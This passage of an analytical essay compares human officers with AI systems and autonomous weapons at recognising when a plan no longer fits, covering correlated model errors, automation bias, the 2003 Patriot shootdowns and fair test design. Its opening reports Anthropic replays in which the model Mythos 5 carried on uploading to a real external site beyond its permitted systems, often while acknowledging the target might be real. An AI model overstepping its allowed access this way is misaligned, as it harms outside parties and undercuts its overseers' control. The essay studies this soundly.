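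The similarity ends at the third step, changing the action. Anthropic replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the upload and added evidence that the site was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the test stayed at about 45 percent. The model often went ahead while acknowledging that the target might be real, whereas there is no reason to think that Rogers would have fired at an aircraft he took for an airliner.

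The model stopped short of uploading the package to the real site only when it was told unambiguously that it was on the public internet or reminded which systems it was allowed to touch. The reminder's effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic called this a momentum effect. It is closer to plan continuation error, as in the Flight 1420 accident, than to scenario fulfillment.

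It is also less certain that Mythos 5 failed without noticing, whereas nobody seriously doubts that the crew believed it was facing a fighter. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when Anthropic told it that the answer was a private note, and in 13 percent otherwise. Tools that translate the model's internal activity into words gave weak hints of doubts that it had not written down. Anthropic found no sign that the model deliberately misread the evidence or tried to hide its actions.

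The crew had about seven minutes, in the middle of a gun battle. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run and were in no danger, so time pressure can't explain their mistake. Not being allowed to end a broken task without penalty may explain some of it. When Anthropic changed the internal research model's instructions to allow this, the model gave up in every replay soon after its original target had disappeared. A commander can write similar permission into an order.

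These incidents can't show how often models make this mistake, because most of the roughly 141,000 records Anthropic first searched, all from tests in which a model might have reached the internet, gave the model no occasion to take a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic later rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as an actual simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. However, the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

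### Whether machines have escaped scenario fulfillment

Arkin hoped that robots would avoid scenario fulfillment, which means forcing contradictory evidence to fit an initial interpretation, partly because engineers could design them without fear or anger. Some of the language models in these studies still made this error, even though they were not in battle. His hope has therefore not held for language models, the machines best able to interpret a commander's intent.

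His narrower claim, that engineers could build a robot without this fault, is still open. The medical tests and the Anthropic incidents don't show how the limited, rule-based systems he had in mind would behave, because those systems are a different kind of machine.

The fault also varies between models. Anthropic found less biased reasoning in its newest models than in earlier ones. More training aimed at good conduct reduced the bias on a test kept out of training, which suggests that engineers can at least weaken it. The company could not find a single root cause for the bias in Mythos 5.

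## Whether anyone else catches the error: crews, human monitors and fleets of identical machines

When a captain misreads the enemy's movements, her deputy, a neighboring company or headquarters may catch the mistake in time to limit the harm. A captain and a swarm that make the same number of mistakes may therefore not be equally dangerous.

Having other people around doesn't guarantee that an error will be corrected. Sailors aboard the USS Sides recognized the airliner in 1988, but no warning reached the Vincennes. To catch an error, a second person has to see the situation differently from the first, speak up and be listened to. Engineers can easily make a second machine raise an alert when it disagrees with the first, but it may produce exactly the same assessment.

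### The same flaw in every machine

Scharre thought this made autonomous weapons dangerous in a way that soldiers are not. A software flaw in one machine probably exists in every identical machine, so a whole fleet could attack friendly forces before anyone intervened, which he called "mass fratricide". Soldiers' mistakes "tend to be idiosyncratic", and thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same one.

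Correlated failure occurs when many units fail at once because they share a cause of error. This happened to eight F-22s, which all had their computers fail on the same flight across the international date line.

The damage also depends on how much a weapon can do before someone stops it. Scharre compared several weapons that could use the same radar-seeking software. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that a person has picked. A Harpy picks its own radar, but it can destroy only one. A drone with several missiles could keep hitting the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and other drones of its type could be doing the same elsewhere.

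Suppose 20 units guard 20 river crossings, and the enemy bypasses all of them on the same day. If captains lead the units, each captain has a 30% chance of failing to notice that the plan no longer fits, independently of the others. If identical machines guard the crossings, there is a 10% chance that their software can't recognize this kind of bypass, in which case all 20 fail to notice.

On average the machines miss two bypasses and the captains six, but the machines are far more likely to all miss at once. The chance of that is 1 in 10 for the machines. For the 20 captains it is 0.3 to the 20th power, or about 3 in 100 billion. The table shows the chance of defeat under three assumptions about how many misses the army can survive.

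| What would lose the battle | Independent captains | Identical machines |
|---|---|---|
| At least one unit misses | 99.9% | 10% |
| More than half the units miss | 1.7% | 10% |
| All 20 units miss | 3 in 100 billion | 10% |

Correlation is therefore not always bad. If a single gap lets the enemy through, or a single wrong shot could start a war, the identical machines are much safer, because on most days none of them fails. If each miss leads to the same number of deaths, only the average number of misses matters, and the machines again do better. Scharre's argument applies when an army can absorb scattered failures but not a general one, which is often the case. For example, a reserve battalion might plug six gaps but not 20.

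These figures also assume that the misleading situation arises by chance. An enemy who captures one machine can learn what fools it, then create that situation at every crossing on the same morning. Enemies also deceive people, but a ruse that fools one captain may not fool the next.

### What soldiers have in common

Captains aren't really independent either. They have attended the same schools and learned the same doctrine, and they may all read the same intelligence summary. Suppose that on one day in five, headquarters wrongly reports that the enemy is coming by the bridges. Each captain misses the bypass with probability 0.7 on those days and 0.2 on other days, so the average probability of a miss is still 0.3.

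The chance that all 20 miss rises to about 1.6 in 10,000, still small. But the chance that more than half miss rises from 1.7 percent to 19 percent, which is nearly twice the figure for the machines. One bad report from headquarters can deprive the captains of most of the advantage that Scharre described.

There is some evidence that trained people share mistakes. Most of the five doctors who took the mARC-QA test got the same 20 questions wrong. But people given the same information don't always reach the same conclusion. In the 1989 experiment, pairs of army analysts favored different routes after seeing the same reports.

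The assumption that all the machines fail together is also too strict. Drones at different crossings see different things, so a flaw that appears only in river mist won't affect a drone in sunshine. An army could also run two kinds of software. Suppose ten drones use model A and ten use model B, and each model misses 10 percent of the time. If the models fail independently, the chance that all 20 drones miss falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, though the chance that at least ten miss rises to 19 percent. If model B fails half the time when model A does, the chance that all 20 miss is 5 percent. So an army that mixes its models needs to know how often they fail together.

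### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one set, where every question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from picking among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong option would attract people too.

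Voting is less useful when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often went against it.

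Newer systems share mistakes too. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven systems, including Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, 32 real patient cases that doctors had picked as likely to mislead them. All seven failed the same 11 cases. On one image of a hip, all seven overlooked the same second fracture, so a second opinion from another company's system would not have helped. But the systems failed 79 percent of the time overall. If the cases were equally hard and the failures independent, all seven would still fail about six of the 32 by chance, so the result shows some correlation, but less than 11 shared failures suggest.

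Copies of a single model provide almost no check on one another. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 small and medium-sized models to estimate quantities that nobody can look up exactly. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7 percent. It would have reduced the error by 74 to 79 percent if the copies had been unbiased on each question.

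By a standard formula, N estimates are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent estimates if the errors of any two have correlation r. For two copies of the typical model, the correlation across questions was 0.91, so 30 copies were equivalent to 1.1 independent estimates. For different models it was 0.59, so 30 of them were equivalent to about 1.7. When the copies discussed their answers, their disagreement fell by 93 percent, but their shared error hardly changed. A commander who saw 30 drones reach agreement might wrongly take this for confirmation.

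People seem to do better by this measure, but their errors are far from independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions. For human forecasters, Spiro cited a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research. By the same formula, 30 such people would be equivalent to between three and eight independent ones. The human range comes from other questions, and forecasters at home have more varied sources of information than captains in one battalion, so captains' real advantage could be smaller.

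Better models may not solve this problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared the trading decisions of seven models and found that more capable pairs behaved more alike. Sharing a developer made no clear difference. In a simulated market with a known true price, adding more models kept the market price closer to the true one when their information was accurate. When every model received the same false commentary about the true price, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level in a market of random traders. A false intelligence report that reached every drone in a swarm might have a similar effect, though a market is a very different setting.

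Engineers can reduce correlated errors by choosing models that behave differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a method based on file compression to measure how differently 38 models put text together. The most dissimilar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Model family is a poor guide to which models will make different errors. In the fact-checking experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using a checker from a different family did not reduce shared errors. The largest improvement, ten percentage points, came from the pair of models whose errors overlapped least.

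Combining models is still worthwhile. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, the gain from combining models was less than half of what would be expected if the models failed independently. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among four models could be a good sign that an answer was right. When all four were actually wrong, they had made the same assumption, such as reporting energy in the usual unit when the question needed another. A swarm with mixed models would probably catch some individual slips but miss errors that come from what the models' training had in common.

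### Judging people and machines as a team

Scharre thought that choosing between people and machines was a "false choice" for armies. He pointed to chess, where a person working with a program had been able to beat either one alone. His military example was C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Its computer tracks friendly aircraft and marks the sky around them as off limits more precisely than a person could. A human operator confirms each target before the system fires.

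In this arrangement the person also creates a pause between shots, because the weapon needs approval each time it fires. An operator who fails to notice that the software has misidentified an aircraft may therefore still prevent further errors. Scharre compared this to the "circuit breakers" that halt trading when share prices fall too fast.

Human-machine teaming needs time. Scharre noted that when chess players had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing to the program and might make its play worse. An operator facing a barrage of missiles has even less time. A captain deciding whether to leave a bypassed bridge may have an hour, so teaming is more promising for that kind of decision.

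C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College gave the most recent version of the team view in *From Reliability to Fit* (2026). Pfaff accepted that reliability is a good standard for a classifier, because someone can check whether an object labeled "tank" is a tank. It works less well for a plan or a prediction of what the enemy intends. As Orasanu and Martin warned about airline crews, a good or bad outcome doesn't show whether the decision was sound.

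For such cases, Pfaff wanted commanders to ask whether the whole system of people, machines and procedures fits its surroundings. To fit, the system has to present the relevant information clearly, produce plausible explanations of it, and revise those explanations as results come in. In his longer study, *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) adds that this standard "complements" reliability, so he was not proposing to drop error rates.

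In Pfaff's example, a program flags the spacing of enemy armored vehicles in a valley as odd for either attack or defense, which tired soldiers might miss. Soldiers suggest that the vehicles may be a feint, or may be protecting something valuable such as air defenses, and have the program look for radio signals and supply trucks that would support either idea. This is a good answer to Hunter and Bowen's claim that command needs abduction, because the machine doesn't have to do all of it when soldiers come up with the explanations.

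Fit is harder to use as a test of whether a team will notice when a plan no longer fits. Pfaff wanted commanders to assess fit over repeated rounds of decisions, but a team may do well for thirty quiet days and fail on the day the plan stops working. He remarked that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive. But a warship's crew can't make up for shooting down an airliner by correctly identifying the next hundred.

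Pfaff's reason for moving away from reliability is also weaker for misfits than for plans in general. It may be impossible to know whether a plan was the best one, but we can know whether a company at the bridge was still protecting the town at noon. Trainers can stage such a case and count how often a team gets it right.

Teams with better machines may also have fewer people, and so fewer who can say that something looks wrong. Pfaff cited an American corps in which 20 people with AI support did fire-support work that had required many more during the Iraq War.

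### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq were human-machine teams. On 24 March 2003, one battery's computer misclassified a British Tornado as a missile. The electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves should have exposed the error, but it failed. The operator was then the only remaining check, and approved the shot.

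The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. In passages that Scharre quotes, the Board wrote that the identification system "performed very poorly" and had done so in many training exercises. The Board was "puzzled" that the known fault had never been robustly fixed. According to SpaceNews, it also concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that the troops should have had a larger role in choosing targets.

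John Hawley, the army psychologist who wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017), has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In an earlier article, he and his colleagues described the crews' attitude as "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". An army investigation also criticized Patriot units for "trusting the system without question".

This explains why three checks gave so little protection. If each check independently failed one time in ten, all three would fail together once in 1,000 cases. But if the operator usually believed the computer and approved nine out of ten wrong identifications that reached the console, all three would fail about nine times in 1,000, almost as often as if there were no operator.

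The second shootdown, on 2 April, followed from a precaution that crews took after the loss of the Tornado. They kept their batteries on standby so that they could not fire automatically. One battery then detected what seemed to be an incoming ballistic missile but was probably electronic interference, and the operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. It was still set to fire automatically, which the operator either did not know or had forgotten, so it launched a missile at once. The missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18, and investigators never found out why it had gone toward that aircraft.

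Scharre argued that people had nevertheless kept these errors from causing mass fratricide, because they could stop the system once they saw it going wrong. The flaw behind the first shootdown could well have recurred. A day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 allied flights, there were millions of possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a million encounters would lead to 100 mistaken attacks.

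Scharre is probably right that human control limited the damage, though nobody can know what a fully autonomous Patriot would have done. But the operators did not catch the wrong identification of the Tornado, and people halted the system only after it had killed two airmen. The Patriot record therefore supports keeping people who can stop a weapon between shots, but it is poor evidence that they will notice the first error.

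### When the human monitor trusts the machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Pfaff repeated a warning from a 2021 book by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. People stop checking a machine that almost never fails.

This can't always be true of ordinary errors. Suppose a machine makes one error in 100 decisions, and an alert monitor catches 80 percent of the errors. Two errors get through in every 1,000 decisions. If engineers reduce the machine's rate to one error in 1,000 decisions, only one gets through even if the monitor catches nothing.

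The warning is much stronger for misfits, the situations in which the plan no longer applies. Engineers may have improved the machine only on ordinary cases, so that it still misses half of the misfits. If an alert monitor caught 80 percent of those misses, 10 percent of all misfits would get past the team. If months of correct answers have made the monitor careless and he catches only 10 percent of the misses, 45 percent of all misfits get past. The team has then become worse at the task for which the army wanted a person there, even though the machine's overall record has improved.

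It is uncertain how careless monitors become. The War College players who were slow to see through the machine's plan are only one anecdote. Spiro looked for a similar effect among forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, after ChatGPT became available. Their forecasts moved in the direction that language models favored, but a general movement toward the right answer explained the change. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence. Skilled forecasters with months to think are also among the people least likely to defer to a machine, and a tired operator at a console may be more like the Patriot crews.

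Monitors might stay more alert if trainers sometimes inserted a wrong identification and then told them whether they had caught it. Scharre wanted training that requires operators to use their own judgment, because he thought that without it there would be a human in the loop "in name only".

A monitor also helps less if he tends to make the same mistakes as the machine. Spiro compared the subjects on which models and people were too confident that something would happen. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar, perhaps because the models had learned from human writing. This result is weak because it covers only five subject areas. If it holds more widely, an officer and a model could both expect the enemy at the bridge for the same reason.

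### When the link is cut

Jamming can cut an uncrewed vehicle off from its human monitor. Scharre described three rules that the vehicle could follow when it loses contact. Under a "fail-safe" rule, it may attack only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" rule also lets it use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" rule lets it choose and attack new targets.

These rules govern only when a machine may fire, and it could respond to a misfit in other ways. A swarm at the bypassed bridge could follow the fail-safe rule and still move toward the town, block the road with obstacles, or send one drone back into radio range. A designer can therefore let a swarm respond to a misfit without letting it select new targets. The town may still fall if only force would stop the enemy, but a mistaken swarm would do far less harm.

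Jamming is also seldom total. Scharre expected capable armies to keep some short-range, low-capacity links that resist jamming. A person in a nearby vehicle could then approve targets for drones farther forward, because sending an image of the target and a yes or no takes little capacity. This keeps a human check, but the person sees only what the drones send. If the drones' software fails to recognize that the column at the ford matters, nobody in the vehicle will receive a picture of it.

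A company that loses its radio still has a hundred people in it, any of whom may hear the engines or question the captain's decision. A swarm of identical drones that loses its link still has many cameras, but the figures for copied models suggest that the drones would make nearly the same judgments. Designers could give some drones a different model to look for reasons why the plan may no longer fit. That model would need some influence over what the swarm does, or its warnings would have no more effect than the officer's call of "possible COMAIR".

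### Repairing the fault afterwards

After an error comes to light, an army has to stop it from happening again. With people this is slow and uneven, because instructors must reach every officer, some officers learn more than others, and newcomers start from the beginning. Some navy crews still misidentified aircraft more than thirty years after the Vincennes. When Cohen and colleagues taught officers to question their assessments, accuracy improved in only some scenarios.

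Engineers can correct a software flaw once and send the new version to every machine. This advantage makes a machine's early failures a weaker guide to its later ones. But the army has to decide to fix the flaw. Nobody had properly fixed the known fault in Patriot's identification system before the Tornado's crew died.

Testing also takes time. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, reported that soldiers' trials of one Patriot software version began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013. The last stage was a regression test, which checks whether a change has broken something that worked before. An army at war may not want to wait eight months for an update, but a faulty one would reach every battery as quickly as a good one.

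Such faults are hard to avoid. Scharre cited estimates that even rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, which would mean at least 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would probably never matter.

An update to a language model can also change behavior that nobody meant to change. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions. One failure had disappeared in a later test, where GPT-5.4 answered all 74 questions correctly. Several other results also failed to repeat after six weeks, even with the same instructions and testing software. A commander who had learned where the old version went wrong would have to learn where the new one does.

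An army can limit this risk by updating a few machines first and comparing them with the rest. If 5 of the 20 drones at the crossings receive the new version, a fault in it affects only those 5, though the other 15 keep the old flaw a little longer. Until they are updated, the swarm also has two versions that may fail in different situations.

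## What a fair comparison would measure

To decide whether a machine is worse than a person at noticing that a plan no longer fits, an army must first specify which person it means. The captain at the bridge might be an average company commander, a well-trained and careful one, the best in the army, or whoever is there after two nights without sleep and with a jammed radio. These people would fail at different rates, so a swarm could do better than one of them and worse than another on the same cases.

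### Choosing the person

The average is the easiest standard to explain, and researchers have used it for driverless cars. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute. Per mile, Waymo's driverless taxis had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers in the same places. But the human average includes people who are impaired, drowsy or not paying attention, so a machine can beat it and still make mistakes that an alert driver would not. Similarly, an army that takes the average company commander as its standard could accept a machine that often fails, because in Shattuck's experiment the average officer satisfied the battalion commander only about half the time.

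Even this comparison was hard to make, because people and companies report crashes differently. About half of all crashes go unreported, while for years companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside on a driveway. Of 736 crashes that companies reported on public roads with the automation engaged, the researchers judged that only 22 percent were serious enough for an ordinary person to have reported them to the police. Counting all 736 would have made the machines' crash rate look more than four times as high. Armies would have the same problem, because a drone's software can log every odd decision, while nobody records that a captain misread a report for ten minutes and then corrected herself.

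Using the best human attempt as the standard is much stricter. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design research experiments, has at least two human experts attempt each task with the same time and computing power as the machine, and uses the best attempt as the standard. There may be no single person who could meet that standard every time. If each expert succeeds on 60 percent of tasks, independently of the others, at least one of two will succeed on 84 percent of tasks, and at least one of five on 99 percent. A swarm could therefore lose to the best of five captains and still be better than each of them individually. The standard makes sense for a headquarters that can ask five officers and recognize the best answer, but not for a company that is cut off and has only one captain.

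A commander who must choose tonight between that captain and a swarm should compare the swarm with whoever is available, however tired. But this standard drops when an army treats its people badly. A poor machine could pass because the captains were exhausted, even though letting them sleep would have been cheaper. When an army is deciding what to buy, it should therefore also compare the machine with a rested, well-trained captain.

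### How driving answered the question

Road regulators use a competent driver as the standard for automated cars. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. Where it has no specific rule, the regulation, in the text Lexploria reproduces, requires the system to minimize risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. The UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reported that these cars, too, must match or exceed a competent human driver.

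The "competent and careful driver" standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers, but nobody can look up how often a competent and careful driver crashes, so someone has to define that driver. UN guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the standard as a general concept, calls for manufacturers to explain how they apply it, and does not presume that any one method is best. Manufacturers therefore have a large say in defining the human driver their machine is compared with. A defense contractor that could define the "competent captain" would have the same advantage.

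Waymo compares its software with a computer model of a driver, called NIEON for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all of whom worked for Waymo, tested both in simulation on 16 dangerous situations reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and the model driver prevented 10. That difference is too small to mean much on its own, but the risk of serious injury was also lower with the software in all 16 cases.

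They wrote that no such human driver exists, since everyone looks away from the road sometimes. The model has another advantage over real people. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that the model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best. A person has to pick one without knowing the result.

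The model is too easy to beat in one important respect, though. It starts with the speed and position of Waymo's car at the moment the danger appears, so it tests only how well a driver reacts. This limitation matters when judging a crash in January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was doing 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica when a nine-year-old girl crossed quickly from between stopped cars. The car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car had braked to under 6 mph, and that by the company's model a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph.

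Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, argued instead in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent human driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route.

Braking equally hard over the same distance takes the same amount off the square of the speed. Waymo's model human slowed from 17 mph to 14 mph before impact, which takes off 17² − 14², or 93. A person with the same reactions who had been driving at 10 mph would have hit the girl at under 3 mph (10² − 93 = 7), more gently than Waymo's car did. Slowing to 15 mph would not have been enough, because the person would still have hit her at about 11.5 mph. So whether the car beat a careful human depends on how much a careful human slows down near a school, which we can't learn from Waymo's model.

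A test of captains could have the same flaw. If it begins when the lookout reports engines upstream, it won't credit a captain for posting a patrol at the ford that morning or penalize the swarm for pointing every camera at the bridge road. The test should begin when the unit takes over the bridge, so that these earlier decisions count.

### Asking more of machines than of people

Axios concluded that people hold robots to a higher standard than themselves, and there are decent reasons to do so. A test covers only situations its designers thought of, and a machine's good results may carry over to other situations less reliably than a person's, so a cautious army would want the machine to outscore people by some margin. A software flaw could also disable a whole fleet. And if a machine only has to equal a mediocre captain, its maker has little reason to improve it further, even though software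 may be easier to improve than captains.

The main answer is that waiting also harms people. Suppose captains miss 30 misfits in 100, a swarm misses 20 with no more false alarms, and the army refuses to field the swarm until it misses only 10. For every 100 misfits that arise while the army waits, captains will miss ten more than the swarm would have. This argument is strong on American roads, where nearly 40,000 people die each year in crashes involving human drivers.

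I think the answer is a good argument against a general handicap for machines, but it doesn't rebut the specific reasons for one. A margin for untested situations is sensible, and it should shrink as evidence grows. The risk of a whole fleet failing together should be measured separately. If an army has allowed for both and still demands an extra ten points because the subordinate is a machine, it is counting the same dangers twice.

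Outperforming people is also not always enough. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft of the new UN rules required cars to drive at least as well as a competent driver and to be free of unreasonable risk.

### Why a miss rate is not enough

A fair comparison would measure how often people and machines follow a plan that no longer fits, and how often they abandon one that still does. It needs both rates because a subordinate who abandoned every plan would never miss a misfit but would be useless, while one who followed every plan would never raise a false alarm. The comparison must also account for how often plans stop fitting.

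Suppose 100 missions include 5 in which the plan stops fitting. People miss 60 percent of those misfits and give false alarms on 2 percent of the other 95 missions. A machine misses 40 percent but gives false alarms on 10 percent. The table also includes the two extreme subordinates. Its last two columns give the weighted total of errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as either 5 or 10.

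| Subordinate | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the plan | 5 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| People | 3 | 1.9 | 16.9 | 31.9 |
| Machine | 2 | 9.5 | 19.5 | 29.5 |
| Always abandons the plan | 0 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The machine raises 7.6 extra false alarms for each miss it avoids, so it is preferable only if a miss is more than 7.6 times as bad as a false alarm. At the bridge, a miss probably isn't that much worse, because either mistake loses the town. If the machine's alarm only sends a patrol to the ford, a false alarm wastes a few litres of fuel, and the machine is clearly preferable.

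The share of correct decisions, which many tests report, would be very misleading here. People are right in 95.1 percent of missions and the machine in 88.5 percent, but the subordinate who never thinks about the plan is right in 95 percent.

The break-even point also depends on how often the plan stops fitting. If that happened in 20 missions out of 100, a miss would need to be only 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm for the machine to be the better choice. If it happened in one mission out of 100, a miss would need to be about 40 times as bad. Nobody seems to know the real frequency, and it surely differs between a quiet guard post and a fast-moving attack.

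The machine in this example raises the alarm on weaker evidence than the officers do, but it is no better at telling misfits from ordinary trouble. Psychologists who study detection often assume that the signs of a real problem and the signs of a harmless one follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that the observer picks a threshold for raising the alarm. On that assumption, if an engineer raised the machine's threshold until it gave false alarms on only 2 percent of ordinary missions, it would miss about 70 percent of misfits, compared with 60 percent for the officers. If the officers gave false alarms as often as the machine does now, they would miss only about 30 percent. An army that wanted fewer misses would do better to train its officers to speak up on weaker evidence, provided that the training didn't make them worse at telling misfits from ordinary trouble.

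A fair test should run the machine at several thresholds and compare its misses with people's at the same rate of false alarms. Varying the threshold is harder with people, but testers can ask officers to rate how sure they are that the plan still fits, from 0 to 100, and then apply several cutoffs to the ratings.

### Designing the test

Shattuck's method is a good template, but testers would have to add missions in which the plan still fits, and keep both the people and the machines from guessing how many do. If every second mission contained a surprise, everyone would soon be looking for one, and that helps a lot, as it did for the radiologists who knew what kind of lesion to look for. Putting a surprise in one mission in four might be a workable compromise. Testers can then apply the two error rates to whatever frequency they expect in the field, although people may be less watchful when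 surprises are rarer.

Both sides should have the same information. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, complained that machine-learning researchers had no agreed framework for the human half of such comparisons. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same instructions, response format and outside tools as the AI system. Taken literally, that can be unfair to either side. A captain who gets the enemy's position as a spreadsheet of coordinates has a handicap that the software doesn't. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites research in which incidental task demands hid what a model could do. It seems fairer to give both sides the same facts, in the form each would receive in the field, and to count the time spent preparing them.

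People need preparation too. *TasteVal* recruited experts with directly relevant research experience and paid them to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. For a measure of general ability, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, but a test of mission command needs the officers who would actually receive the order. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks testers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Those details help readers judge whether the human baseline was too weak for a fair comparison.

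The time limit should match the mission. A captain might have an hour to decide whether to leave the bridge, and a ship's crew three minutes to decide whether to fire. A very short limit would mostly test speed, and the machine will nearly always be faster. Both sides should face the surprises at the same point, and the people who write them should have neither built the software nor taught the officers. Each set of cases can be used only once, since anyone who has seen the surprises will expect them.

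The commander who wrote the order should list beforehand the outcomes that would serve the intent, and accept an unexpected method that achieves one of them. Someone else should copy every answer onto a standard form so that the scorers can't tell from the prose which came from officers and which from a language model. The form should also record what the subordinate noticed, how they interpreted it, and whom they told, so that a wrong answer can be traced to something fixable.

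Kusano and colleagues also suggested scoring groups of similar situations separately, as Waymo does for its software, because a good overall average could hide poor results in one group. In the road statistics, for example, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. A swarm might similarly be very good at noticing a bypassed bridge but very bad at noticing that families have started driving home through the area it is guarding.

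The number of cases needed depends on the size of the difference. Testers would need about 95 misfits on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the example, 60 percent against 40. If only 5 missions in 100 contained a misfit, the officers alone would need 1,900 missions. If one in four did, they would need 380, or more if the same few officers each took many cases. Running the software thirty times on one case shows how consistent it is, but doesn't replace testing it on thirty different cases.

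At an hour each, 380 missions would take a lot of officers' time, but other researchers have managed more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) draws on over 800 attempts at tasks by skilled professionals, which took 2,529 hours, more than six times as long. On the longer tasks, these professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, so testers who assumed that skilled people would nearly always succeed would have set the human standard far too high.

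### The Air Force's planning contests

In 2025 the US Air Force tested people against machines on related work in three experiments in Las Vegas, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, several software teams built tools to help battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and the Air Force compared the results with what people produced unaided.

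| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something detected | Decisions about seven times faster with AI | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2 | Match weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes | Officials' statements differ |
| DASH-3 | Plan responses involving air, space, cyber and other forces | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans valid, against 48% of people's |

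The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first task. An Air Force psychologist gave the sevenfold figure in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools*.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software's accuracy in DASH-2 was "on par with human performance". But Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the program, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloudy weather.

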